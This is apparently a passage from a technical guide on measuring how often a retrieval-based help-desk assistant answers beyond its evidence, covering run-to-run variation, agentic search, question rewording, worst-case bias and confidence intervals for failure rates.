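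Both versions are true, so counting different texts overstates the problem for anyone measuring over-grounding. Rounding changes the verdict on a reply only if it affects a choice that matters. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that tiny differences can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close. In the help-desk example, 0.30 and 0.70 are far apart, so rounding should almost never reverse them. If "Yes" and "Our" each had a probability of about 0.50, the greedy answer could depend on how busy the server was. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models and graphics chips and similarly found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

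A near-tie between two tokens earlier in the reply can also matter, even if either choice would be harmless in itself. Once the wording of two runs differs, the model is continuing two different texts, and the token that decides whether the answer fails may have a different probability in each. Long reasoning written before an answer probably contains many such near-ties.

Teams that run their own models can fix this. Horace He rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman then came out identical. This property, called batch invariance, slows the software down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of He's two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding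 the same approach to SGLang, a popular program for running language models.

Even then, the results repeat only on the same hardware and software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that changing only the routine that computes attention (how the model relates each token to the ones before it) altered the text for 39 to 55 percent of prompts. A software upgrade could therefore move some borderline questions from passing to failing, and a team comparing results from before and after might wrongly blame the gate.

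### Variation in systems with many steps

Some evidence suggests that near-ties can together change a test score considerably. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that call a model repeatedly to solve one problem. It covered 12 models, 10 reasoning methods and 6 tasks, generally with 30 runs of each combination. A single run often gave a misleading ranking. On one task that requires combining facts from several documents, the best method beat the second-best in only 77 percent of head-to-head runs.

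To find out how much of this came from random token choice, the group tested three of the methods on a number puzzle, college science problems and sonnet writing at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Two of the nine combinations of method and task scored the same on every run, so they were uninformative. In the other seven, scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more.

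Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that random token choice isn't the main source of the variation. That may go too far, because the methods themselves can be random. One of them, Fleet of Agents, develops many partial solutions at once and uses a procedure modelled on genetic selection to decide which to continue. It could give different results at temperature 0 even if every call to the model repeated perfectly. The group lists this kind of randomness and batching as possible causes, and leaves separating them to future work. Whatever the cause, setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee that a team testing a many-step system will get the same result on each run.

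Some methods ask the model to rate its own partial solutions. In another experiment, the group replaced those ratings with an exact check on the number puzzle, which raised scores and narrowed the spread between runs. Rewriting the instructions and fixing how the software read the answers also raised scores, but left the spread about the same. A gate that asks a model whether the evidence is sufficient probably adds variation in a similar way, since it may open on one run and stay shut on the next. A fixed rule, such as requiring a passage that mentions annual plans, produces the same result for the same passages.

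### When the model chooses its own searches

A system that searches once, using the customer's own words, normally retrieves the same passages on every run. In an agentic system, which searches in a loop, the model generates its search decisions as tokens, so they vary between runs just as its answers do. A small difference in the first search can change everything the model reads afterwards.

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), all at Adobe, measured this in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, using a working agentic assistant that answers questions about product documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each with the same model, tools, documents and settings. For each question, they knew of a page that answers it, and they counted a run as a hit if the assistant retrieved that page.

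The assistant found the page at least once for 69.4 percent of the questions and on all ten runs for 50.9 percent. For the 18.5 percent in between, or about 137 questions, it found the page on some runs and missed it on others. The hit rate across all runs was 61.5 percent, which implies a hit rate of about 57 percent on those inconsistent questions. Running every question once would probably have given an overall hit rate close to 61.5 percent, but it wouldn't have shown which questions were inconsistent.

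An assistant can over-ground its answer when its search misses a relevant page. Suppose the help desk does have a page on annual plans. On one run the assistant searches for "annual plan refund" and finds it. On the next it searches for "refund policy" and gets only the monthly page. The question is the same, but the assistant has sufficient evidence only on the first run. A team that tests with live search therefore has to label the evidence for each run separately to know whether the run belongs in the denominator for sufficient or insufficient evidence.

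The effects of search and writing multiply. If the assistant misses the annual-plan page on 40 percent of runs, and over-grounds on 30 percent of the runs where it has only the monthly page, customers will see an over-grounded answer on 12 percent of all runs. A test that supplies the monthly page directly would find over-grounding on 30 percent of runs, and one that supplies the annual-plan page would find none. Supplying the documents is the better way to study the gate because it removes the variation in search, but it doesn't show how often customers will see the failure.

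### Where runs part ways

Gupta and colleagues also tried to find the step at which runs begin to differ. Ten runs give 45 pairs of answers to each question, and they used a language model to judge whether the two answers in each pair had the same meaning. About a quarter of the pairs (8,092) differed in meaning. For each of these, they compared the records of the two runs and noted the first difference.

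| First difference between the two runs | Share of divergent pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches (their number, type or content) | 43.9% |
| Final text only, after matching searches | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| One run took extra steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common difference was the number of searches the assistant made at once in the first round, which accounted for 20.1 percent of the divergent pairs. For a question about admin and usage reporting in one product, one run made four searches, including one on audit logs, while another made three that focused on admin reporting. On another question, one run searched the documentation and another answered without searching.

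The 1,454 pairs that differed only in their final text are the closest to the help-desk example with one decisive word. In 185 of them, the two answers contradicted each other on a fact. When asked what a development sandbox is, the assistant said in one run that production sandboxes cannot be reset, and in another that they can be, with caution. Both runs followed the same search process, so a record of the searches would not have revealed the problem.

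The table shows where runs first differ, which may not be why their answers differ. A pair falls under "searches" even if the model would have written two different answers from identical passages. Gupta and colleagues also set aside the pairs whose answers agreed. If those pairs differed in their searches just as often, the searches would explain much less than 43.9 percent suggests. The group's cut-offs for what counts as a difference also matter, since 823 of the 3,555 pairs under "searches" showed only slight differences in wording that built up over the whole run. Search planning could plausibly cause most of the inconsistency, but the group hasn't yet run the obvious test, which is to fix the number of searches and see whether the answers become more consistent.

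Most of the variation was harmless. The group compared answers using two measures on which 1 is a perfect match. The answers averaged 0.90 on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, and 0.49 on BLEU, which counts shared runs of words. The assistant usually said much the same thing in different words, so a test that flags every change in wording would raise many false alarms.

### More complete answers, less support

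The Adobe group also ran a simpler system that searches once and then answers. It found the right page about as often as the agentic one, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the two systems' answers very differently.

| Measure | Simpler system | Agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct page retrieved | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Claims that the retrieved documents support | 95.7% | 82.9% |
| Claims that are correct | 82.8% | 80.9% |
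| Completeness of the answer | 74.4% | 97.0% |

In the simpler system, 4.3 percent of claims were unsupported, compared with 17.1 percent in the agentic one. The agentic system's answers were also far more complete. An assistant that tries to cover every part of a question has more opportunities to go beyond its documents, which could explain both results. The agentic system kept searching 89.8 percent of the time after it had found the right page, but the extra searching did not prevent unsupported claims.

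These percentages count claims, including side remarks, so they don't mean that 17.1 percent of the answers were over-grounded. Gupta and colleagues also didn't check the judge against human labels, so nobody can use a calibration sample to correct its figures. A judge might, for example, miss support more often when an answer is long and draws on many pages. The study covers one system in one company, at an unstated temperature. Search is likely to vary between runs elsewhere too, but the exact percentages will probably differ.

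### Repeated testing for safety failures

Safety research measures more directly how often a model fails to decline when it is asked the same thing many times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrows a method from electronics, where engineers subject parts to heat or vibration to make them fail sooner. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing sends a model the same prompt many times, labels each reply as a pass or a failure, and uses higher sampling temperatures as the stress.

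The prompts come from a benchmark of safety and security risks. A reply fails if it gives harmful guidance, doesn't clearly refuse a harmful request or is incoherent. The benchmark doesn't involve documents, so the failure rates don't measure how often a model over-grounds. But the same method can be used for over-grounding, because in both cases the aim is to measure how often a model answers when it should have declined.

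Broadwater began with Gemma 3N E4B, a small open model from Google, and collected 100 replies per prompt at each temperature. The model failed in about 5.5 percent of replies at temperature 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.

The main experiment compared Gemma with GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 90 other prompts. Each model gave 100 replies per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8. This time temperature made little difference to Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen, but GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate fell from about 8 percent at T = 0 to about 3 percent at T = 0.8. Most of its failures at T = 0 were incoherent replies, and greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself, so the improvement may have little to do with refusing.

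A shorter account of the work, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), describes a stronger effect of temperature. The longer paper's finding of a weaker effect deserves more weight because it compares equal numbers of replies to the same prompts at each temperature and gives intervals.

The 5.5 percent failure rate at T = 0 could mean that every prompt fails about once in 18 attempts, or that about one prompt in 18 fails every time. Greedy decoding should mostly produce the second pattern, and other figures in the shorter paper suggest that it did. When the four models gave three replies to each prompt at T = 0, 81.7 percent of the model-prompt pairs had no failures, while the average failure rate was 14.4 percent. The other 18.3 percent must therefore have failed on about 79 percent of their replies, on average. Broadwater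 takes the failures at T = 0 as a sign that the model behaves inconsistently even at that setting, but prompts that fail every time would produce the same rate.

The calculations also treat each reply as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation and warns that replies may be correlated, for instance because of server conditions, which would make the uncertainty greater than calculated. The problem is worst at T = 0, because if a model gives the same reply 100 times, the team learns very little about that prompt from the last 99.

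Independence matters less for predicting the number of failures. Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries, so a rate of 5.5 percent would mean about 5,500 failures in 100,000 queries. That average holds even if failures come in clusters, as long as the test resembles real use. A help desk's test suite should therefore contain borderline questions in roughly the proportion that customers ask them, or the team should reweight the results to match.

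### Which temperature to test at

A team that wants to know how often customers will see a failure should test at the temperature customers get. The team can't measure the rate at one temperature and convert it to another, because the conversion depends on the probabilities of the decisive tokens, which differ from question to question. In a system with several components, the test should use each component's production settings. The model that plans the searches may run at one temperature and the model that writes the answer at another, and changing either could change the rate.

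A higher temperature helps find failures that would otherwise take too long to appear. Suppose the help desk runs at T = 0.5, and the over-grounded answer, "Yes", would have a probability of 0.05 at T = 1. It would appear about once in 360 runs at the deployed setting, but about once in 20 at T = 1. A team that finds the failure at T = 1 should then rerun the question at T = 0.5 before reporting how often the failure happens.

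Raising the temperature makes a failure less frequent if "Yes" is already the more likely token, as the right-hand column of the first table shows. A very high temperature can also produce nonsense that customers would never see. Broadwater used T = 1 only for the initial calibration and 0.8 or below when comparing models, to stay closer to common deployment settings.

Many teams test at temperature 0 because they want results others can reproduce. This is the right choice if the production system also runs at temperature 0, though the team should still repeat each question to catch near-ties. If production uses any other temperature, the test may give consistent results, but for a configuration that no customer uses.

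A failure rate can be reproducible even when individual replies aren't. If two teams each do 1,000 independent runs of a system that over-grounds 30 percent of the time, they will get different replies, but their measured rates will usually be within about 4 percentage points of each other.

Teams that run their own models can make a test both realistic and exactly repeatable. Software picks tokens with a random-number generator, which produces the same sequence again if it is given the same starting number, or seed. As *The Token Not Taken* explains, a seed controls the random choice of tokens, but preventing differences in rounding takes batch-invariant software. With both, a team could run every question once with each of 20 seeds at the deployed temperature, and get the same 20 replies to each question whenever it repeats the test on the same hardware and software. This is harder with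 a hosted model. Potatmitis and colleagues report that most of the providers they used offer no seed, and that a seed doesn't guarantee the same output where one is available.

Temperature 0 is still useful for debugging, since a developer tracing an error wants as little as possible to change between runs. One could also argue for deploying the system at temperature 0. A failure that happens every time is easier to find and fix than one that happens on 30 percent of runs, and if the system is more likely to decline than to answer, the failure disappears. The danger is that a question that failed on 70 percent of runs would now fail for nearly every customer who asks it until somebody notices.

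Some providers don't let teams set the temperature, so those teams can't test with greedy decoding or a deliberately high temperature. However, their customers get the same setting they test, so repeated runs measure the deployed rate directly. The provider could change that setting, so these teams should record the model version and date with every result and repeat the test from time to time.

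## How the wording of a question changes the failure rate

Repeated runs show how often one wording fails, but customers word the same question in many ways. Rewording a question can change the failure rate by changing which passages the search retrieves, how the model interprets them, or both. A team needs to know which of these is happening, because a better search component won't help if the model misreads the right passages.

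### Three ways to ask about a refund

| | Wording |
|---|---|
| A | "Do you refund annual plans?" |
| B | "can i get my money back on a yearly sub" |
| C | "How do I claim the refund on my annual plan?" |

Wording A shares the words "refund" and "plans" with the monthly page, so even a simple keyword search will probably find that page. Wording B is less tidy but might get the better outcome. It shares almost none of the page's vocabulary, so a keyword search might return a page about cancelling instead, and the assistant might then decline because nothing it has read mentions refunds.

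Wording C asks how to get the refund, which presupposes that it exists. The search will probably return the same monthly page as for A, and that page explains how to request a refund, so the model could naturally reply, "You can request it from your account page." The page supports the only claim this reply states, but the reply also implies that annual plans are refundable. Whoever labels the answers therefore has to count what a reply takes for granted as one of its claims. Unlike the premise of Xie and colleagues' question about how many eggs tigers lay, which is false, the premise here is left open by the documents, and a proper reply says so.

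C isn't strictly a paraphrase of A, because it is a "how" question rather than a "whether" question. It still belongs in the suite because customers will ask it and the assistant should decline both questions for the same reason. A team should report C separately so that readers don't mistake the effect of its presupposition for an effect of phrasing alone.

### Holding the passages fixed

To separate the two routes, a team can give the model the same passages for every wording and see how much of the variation remains. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, describes such a test. The group wrote several paraphrases of each question and measured three things. The first was how far the retrieved passages overlapped, using the Jaccard similarity of each pair of wordings:

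overlap = passages that both wordings retrieve / passages that either wording retrieves

The second was how often the answers agreed when each wording retrieved its own passages. The third was how often they agreed when every wording came with the passages retrieved for the original question. A larger model judged whether two answers agreed. The group used greedy decoding. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with five passages per question:

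| Question set | Overlap of passages | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| Musique | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| ELI5 | 27.1% | 62.8% | 74.2% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% |

With this much overlap, two wordings typically shared only two or three of their five passages. Giving the model the same passages for both wordings removed about half of the disagreement in TriviaQA (from 22.2 to 11.5 percent) and a quarter in HotpotQA, with the other datasets in between. At least half of the disagreement therefore remained in every dataset, although some of that may be the judge's error. Wording clearly affects this model's answers both directly and through the passages retrieved, but larger models may well be steadier.

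Agreement is not the same as a low failure rate. An assistant that gives the 14-day answer to every wording agrees with itself perfectly. To study over-grounding, a team should compare failure rates, and if the system searches only once it can vary each route separately by searching with one wording and showing the model another. Suppose the failure rates for A and C came out like this:

| | Model reads A | Model reads C |
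|---|---|---|
| **Search uses A** | 20% | 45% |
| **Search uses C** | 25% | 60% |

The failure rate rises by 25 points when only the wording the model reads changes, by 5 when only the wording used for the search changes, and by 40 when both change. Together, the two changes add 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects. A test that always used A's passages would have missed 15 of the 40 points. As with any live search, the team should also label the evidence for each row.

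### Errors that recur and errors that come and go

Rewording the questions in a test suite can change which ones fail while leaving the overall score almost the same. In the HotpotQA test above, the model got 37.0 percent of the original questions and 36.4 percent of the paraphrases exactly right, even though the answers disagreed in more than a third of the pairs.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, looked for this pattern in 16 older open models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about facts and varied each prompt 10 to 50 times. For most question sets, they only shuffled the worked examples or the answer options. For one set, Wiki-FACTOR, they had a small language model reword the text ten times. The standard deviation of accuracy across these rewordings was only 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, but 37 to 48 percent of the questions, depending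 on the model, got a different answer under at least one rewording.

The paper's headline figure of more than 50 percent comes from Med-HALT, a medical set in which the researchers shuffled the answer options, so it isn't evidence about rewording. The share of questions whose result changes at least once rises with the number of prompts, so a set with 10 prompts is hard to compare with one that has 50.

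Self-consistency, the chance that two prompts drawn at random produce the same answer, is less sensitive to that number. If nine of ten wordings agree, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If eight agree and the other two share a different answer, it is 0.68. Ganesh and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8, so with ten wordings a question counts as consistent if at most one of them gets a different answer. They count wrong answers above the threshold as persistent errors and treat all answers below it as random, including correct ones.

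Models with the same score can differ greatly in how often changes to a question alter their answers. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both scored about 35 percent on Med-HALT, but shuffling the options changed Llama 2's answer on 61 percent of the questions and Llama 3's on 31 percent. At a help desk, a customer who doubts an answer may ask again in other words, which may expose an intermittent error but will make a persistent one seem confirmed.

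The distinction also matters for gates that rely on the model's confidence. Ganesh and colleagues tested four methods that try to detect errors from signals such as the probability the model assigns to its answer. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. They conclude that these methods detect consistency, not correctness. That seems too strong, since the scores did differ between right and wrong answers in half the comparisons, but a confidence gate will probably catch more of the errors that come and go than of the persistent ones.

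Adding retrieval made more answers consistently right. It also made some consistently wrong answers unstable, which the group attributes to the search. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, different wordings retrieved different documents for 73 percent of the questions with unstable answers, 45 percent of those with consistently wrong answers and 27 percent of those with consistently right ones. On a second set, FEVER, the figures were 93, 90 and 88 percent, so changes in the retrieved documents explain very little there. The group also didn't check whether the rewordings kept the meaning of the questions, and a rewording that changes the meaning should retrieve different documents.

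Lower consistency can be an improvement. One Wiki-FACTOR item is about the year a bar owner named Tarracino retired. Without retrieval, the model almost always chose 1992, which is wrong. When retrieval was added, some wordings of the question brought up a document with the correct year, 1989. The model then sometimes chose the right answer, so its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

### When the wording decides whether to search

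Adaptive retrieval systems search only when the model seems to need outside information, so a change of wording can leave the model with no passages at all. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*. One starts a search when the model's token probabilities and attention weights suggest uncertainty. In the other, the model writes its own search requests as it reasons. The group took 500 questions from each of six sets and used GPT-5-mini and other software to produce six variants of each question, including commands, casual versions and misspelled ones. Twelve volunteers also wrote two new versions of each of 600 questions.

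For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, at least one of the two human rewrites reversed the decision to search in up to 55 percent of cases. On the set used to test different temperatures, the share was 44.6 percent at temperature 0 and 45.5 percent at 0.7, so random token choice can't be the main cause of the reversals.

Accuracy could still have fallen by chance, so Jang and colleagues ran the whole evaluation three times at temperature 0.7. They used two models, and added a system that always searches once to the two adaptive methods, which gives 36 combinations of model, method and question set. The human rewrites lowered average accuracy in all 36. In 33 of them the drop was larger than the standard deviations of the original and rewritten questions added together. Here are three of the 36, from the clearest to the least clear:

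| Model, method and question set | Original questions | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, searches when uncertain, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41.0 ± 1.4 | 23.8 ± 0.2 |
| QwQ-32B, writes its own searches, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62.2 ± 1.7 | 57.5 ± 0.4 |
| QwQ-32B, writes its own searches, Natural Questions | 53.5 ± 8.6 | 41.2 ± 10.7 |

This check rules out run-to-run noise as the explanation for most of the drops, but not for the one in the last row. The volunteers rewrote only 100 questions from each set, and the results don't show whether the "original" column covers the same 100 or all 500. If it covers all 500, part of each drop could come from a difference in the questions. Accuracy was also lower in most of the sets in a separate comparison limited to questions with human rewrites, so a difference in the questions probably doesn't fully explain the drops.

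The volunteers had to keep each question's answer the same, but their instructions also allowed "information loss, addition, or simplification". One original question asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier. The rewrite begins "Who was born first director of", which read literally asks for a person instead of a film. The model's searches for the two versions matched at first, but by the fourth search on the rewrite it was looking for the director of a "korean movie" and found none of the evidence it needed. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from lost information, which a team would want to count separately from sensitivity to wording.

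All of these figures measure accuracy and not over-grounding, though a failed search does give the model more chances to over-ground.

### How often a paraphrase changes the cited sites

*Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about companies that write web content to influence AI answers, includes a small experiment on wording. The group tested commercial models with web search on 30 questions about subjects such as travel, health and finance, and on one paraphrase of each question. On average, only 13 percent of the words differed between the two versions. The group then compared the websites that each model cited for each version, measuring distance as 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, so a distance of 1 means the two answers had no cited site in common.

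| Model | Pairs with any change in cited sites | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 100% | 0.869 |
| Gemini-3.1-lite | 100% | 0.698 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 100% | 0.680 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.3% | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 0.593 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | 0.381 |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 0.133 |

The distances are more informative than the percentages, because a pair counts as changed even if its two answers share nine sites and differ on a tenth. GPT-4o's citations changed in 4 of the 30 pairs, and its average distance of 0.133 is only possible if the two answers in each of those four pairs had no site in common. One possible reason is that the model searched for one wording and answered the other from memory, much as in adaptive retrieval.

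Wen and colleagues don't report asking any question twice in the same words. Searches can vary between runs of an unchanged question, so some of this variation might have appeared without any paraphrasing. With little extra work, a team can run each original twice, compare the cited sites, and subtract that average distance from the distance between original and paraphrase to find how much the wording adds. The same control works for failure rates, as long as both wordings get the same number of runs.

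### Building a set of wordings

The best source of different wordings is what customers have typed. A help desk can take a random sample of past messages, remove personal details and group the messages that ask the same thing. This also shows how common each wording is, which the team will need to know when it averages the results across wordings. A new product has no past messages, so people who haven't read the help pages should write the questions. Those who have read them tend to reuse the pages' vocabulary, which makes the search easier.

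Language models write paraphrases easily, but their paraphrases can drift from the original meaning. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* measures the effect of this drift. The Capital One group asked Llama 3.1 70B to paraphrase HotpotQA questions, once with the correct answer and once without it. When the instructions included the answer, they required every paraphrase to have exactly that answer.

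| Questions | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% |
| Paraphrases written with the answer | 36.4% |
| Paraphrases written without the answer | 27.4% |

In one case, a paraphrasing model that didn't have the answer turned a question about a person's nationality into one about their ethnic background. "American" answers the original question but may not answer the new one. A team using paraphrases written without the answer would have found a drop of nearly 10 points and might have blamed the system for it. When the paraphrasing model has the answer, its paraphrase could hint at it, though the group saw no case of this. The system under test doesn't receive the answer; only the paraphrasing model does.

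When the evidence is insufficient to answer a question, there is no answer to use as an anchor, but the matched cases described earlier provide one. If a test page gives annual plans a 30-day refund window, "30 days" is the anchor for every wording of a question about the length of that window, while a question about only whether refunds exist should get "yes". A reviewer can then check each wording against both sets of documents. It should have the expected answer with the annual-plan page and no answer with only the monthly page. "What's your refund policy?" fails the second check because the monthly page answers much of it.

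People, or a model other than the one under test, should check the reworded questions. If the team drops every wording that the system answers badly, it removes the failures it set out to measure. Jang and colleagues had two members of their own group inspect 100 machine-written variants. One passed 96 of them and the other passed 98. The few variants that fail such a check can greatly affect the result if the team later reports the failure rate for the worst wording.

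The team should merge wordings that differ only in a capital letter or a question mark, and record how many customers used them. Such wordings will usually get the same result, so counting them separately would give that result extra weight. The team should keep genuine spelling mistakes, because they can have a large effect that a set of tidy paraphrases could miss. With Llama 3.1 8B and the method that searches when uncertain, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 41.0 percent for the original questions, 39.4 percent when GPT-5-mini turned them into commands, 23.8 percent for the human rewrites and 21.2 percent with spelling mistakes.

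Results depend heavily on who writes the wordings, so a report should state where the wordings came from, what instructions the writers had, whether the writers saw the answer, and how many wordings failed the check. Even human rewrites may not resemble real queries. Jang and colleagues' volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers who knew the field and often used AI tools, and they were rewriting someone else's question.

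### The average and the worst wording

Once a team has a failure rate for each wording, it can summarise them in two ways. The average over likely wordings estimates how often customers see the failure:

average = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here pⱼ is the failure rate of wording j, and wⱼ is the share of customers who use it. Suppose half the customers use wording A, which fails on 20 percent of runs. Another 40 percent use B, which fails on 10 percent, and 10 percent use C, which fails on 60 percent. The weighted average failure rate is 10 + 4 + 6, or 20 percent. Without the weights it would be 30 percent, because C would count as much as A.

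The worst wording has a failure rate of 60 percent. This figure is more relevant if a single wrong answer can do serious harm, or if someone might search for a wording that gets the answer they want. It can also reveal a problem for a particular group, such as customers who write in a second language. But it depends on which wordings the team included, and adding another can never lower it.

The observed worst rate is also biased upward. Suppose ten wordings all have a true failure rate of 20 percent, and the team runs each one 20 times. Some will fail more than four times by chance, and the team will report the highest rate, which will average about 34 percent. With 200 runs of each wording, it would average about 24 percent.

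The same thing happens when the wordings really do differ. Let m be the wording with the highest true rate. The highest observed rate is at least as high as the observed rate for m, whatever happens in the test. The observed rate for m is correct on average, so:

E[highest observed rate] ≥ E[observed rate for m] = highest true rate

The two sides are equal only if no other wording ever has a higher measured failure rate than m by luck. Testing more questions doesn't remove the bias. If a team averages the results for the worst wording of each of 500 questions, most of those 500 figures err in the same direction.

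A simple remedy is to use one batch of runs to choose the worst wording and a fresh batch to estimate its rate. In the example with ten equal wordings, the fresh runs would give 20 percent on average. The wording chosen from the first batch may not be the worst, so the new estimate tends to fall slightly below the highest true rate, but it is still a fair estimate for the chosen wording.

The bias also affects comparisons. If a team tests its old gate with 5 wordings and its new one with 20, the new gate may have the higher worst rate only because testing more wordings gives more chances of a high rate by luck. A fair comparison uses the same wordings and the same number of runs for both gates, with the number of each depending on the team's budget.

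## Estimating the failure rate from repeated runs

A team has to estimate the true failure rate from a count, such as 3 failures in 30 runs, by working out which rates could plausibly have produced it. For one wording of one question, this takes only basic probability. Estimating the rate for a whole suite is harder, because ten runs of the same question usually provide much less information about the suite than one run each of ten questions.

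### The chance of catching a failure

Suppose the help-desk assistant over-grounds the annual-plan question with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. One run passes with probability 1 − p, and n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.10, a single run misses the failure 90 percent of the time, and ten runs catch it 65 percent of the time. To find how many runs catch it 95 percent of the time, set (1 − p)^n to at most 0.05 and take logarithms:

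n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

This gives 28.4, so the team needs 29 runs.

| Failure rate per run | Chance that ten runs catch it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 97% | 9 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

For small p, the number in the last column is close to 3/p. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 for safety tests that look for harmful replies occurring 1 percent of the time.

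The runs must be independent. Some systems store their replies and return the stored copy when the same question comes in again, so 29 runs would give only one independent result. A team should turn off this storage before testing, unless it wants to measure the stored replies.

### An interval for one question

If the assistant fails on 3 of 30 runs, the observed rate p̂ is 10 percent. The textbook 95 percent interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which here runs from −0.7 to 20.7 percent. A negative failure rate is impossible, and with no failures at all the formula gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.)

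They recommend the Wilson interval instead. It contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from p and not from p̂. Solving for p gives:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The exact interval, published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. It includes every rate at which counts at least as high as the observed one, and counts at least as low, would each occur at least 2.5 percent of the time.

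| Method | Interval for 3 failures in 30 runs | How often it contains a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −0.7% to 20.7% | 81% |
| Wilson | 3.5% to 25.6% | 97% |
| Exact | 2.1% to 26.5% | 99% |

The figures in the last column are sums of binomial probabilities for 30 runs. The textbook interval performs poorly because it misses the true rate whenever the team sees no failures or only one. The exact interval guarantees at least 95 percent coverage but tends to be wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval.

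All these intervals are wide. With one failure in ten runs, the Wilson interval is 1.8 to 40 percent. Ten runs will usually reveal a frequent failure, but they give only a rough estimate of its rate.

### When no run fails

A clean result needs a bound instead of an estimate. If 30 runs produce no failures, the highest rate still compatible with that is the one at which 30 clean runs would happen just 5 percent of the time:

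(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 9.5 percent. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 10 percent here, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 paper by Eypasch and colleagues that urged doctors to report such a bound for complications that have not yet occurred.

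Statistical software often prints 11.6 percent for the same data, because it puts 2.5 percent in each tail instead of 5 percent in one. Either figure is fine if the team states which it used.

Kaur's paper compares pairs of possible failure rates to show that a clean result is good evidence against a common failure but almost no evidence about how rare a rare failure is. Thirty clean runs are about five times as likely if the assistant fails 5 percent of the time as if it fails 10 percent of the time, but only 1.16 times as likely at 0.5 percent as at 1 percent.

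A report should always give the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined what AI developers publish about their tests, points out that "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean zero failures. For example, one failure in 300 runs is 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

### The EverydayGPT audit

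The zero-failure bound is useful for interpreting published claims of perfect grounding. *EverydayGPT* (Nahal, 2026) describes a small question-answering system whose gate chooses whether to copy an answer from the retrieved passages, have a language model write one, or refuse. Two annotators checked 300 of the system's responses for unsupported claims, invented names, wrong numbers, invented citations and distortions of the source, and found none.

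By the formula above, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 1.0 percent. Nahal warns more generally that 300 samples have limited power to detect rare events and that the result should not be taken as a guarantee.

The 1 percent bound covers both the answers that the system copied from the passages and those that the language model wrote, and it is much weaker for the written ones alone. The system copied 85 percent of its answers, and a copied sentence can hardly contain a claim that the passages lack. The language model wrote between 7.5 and 15 percent, depending on how one counts a "fallback" category. If the sample had the same mix, it contained between 22 and 45 written answers, and the bound for those is between 6 and 13 percent.

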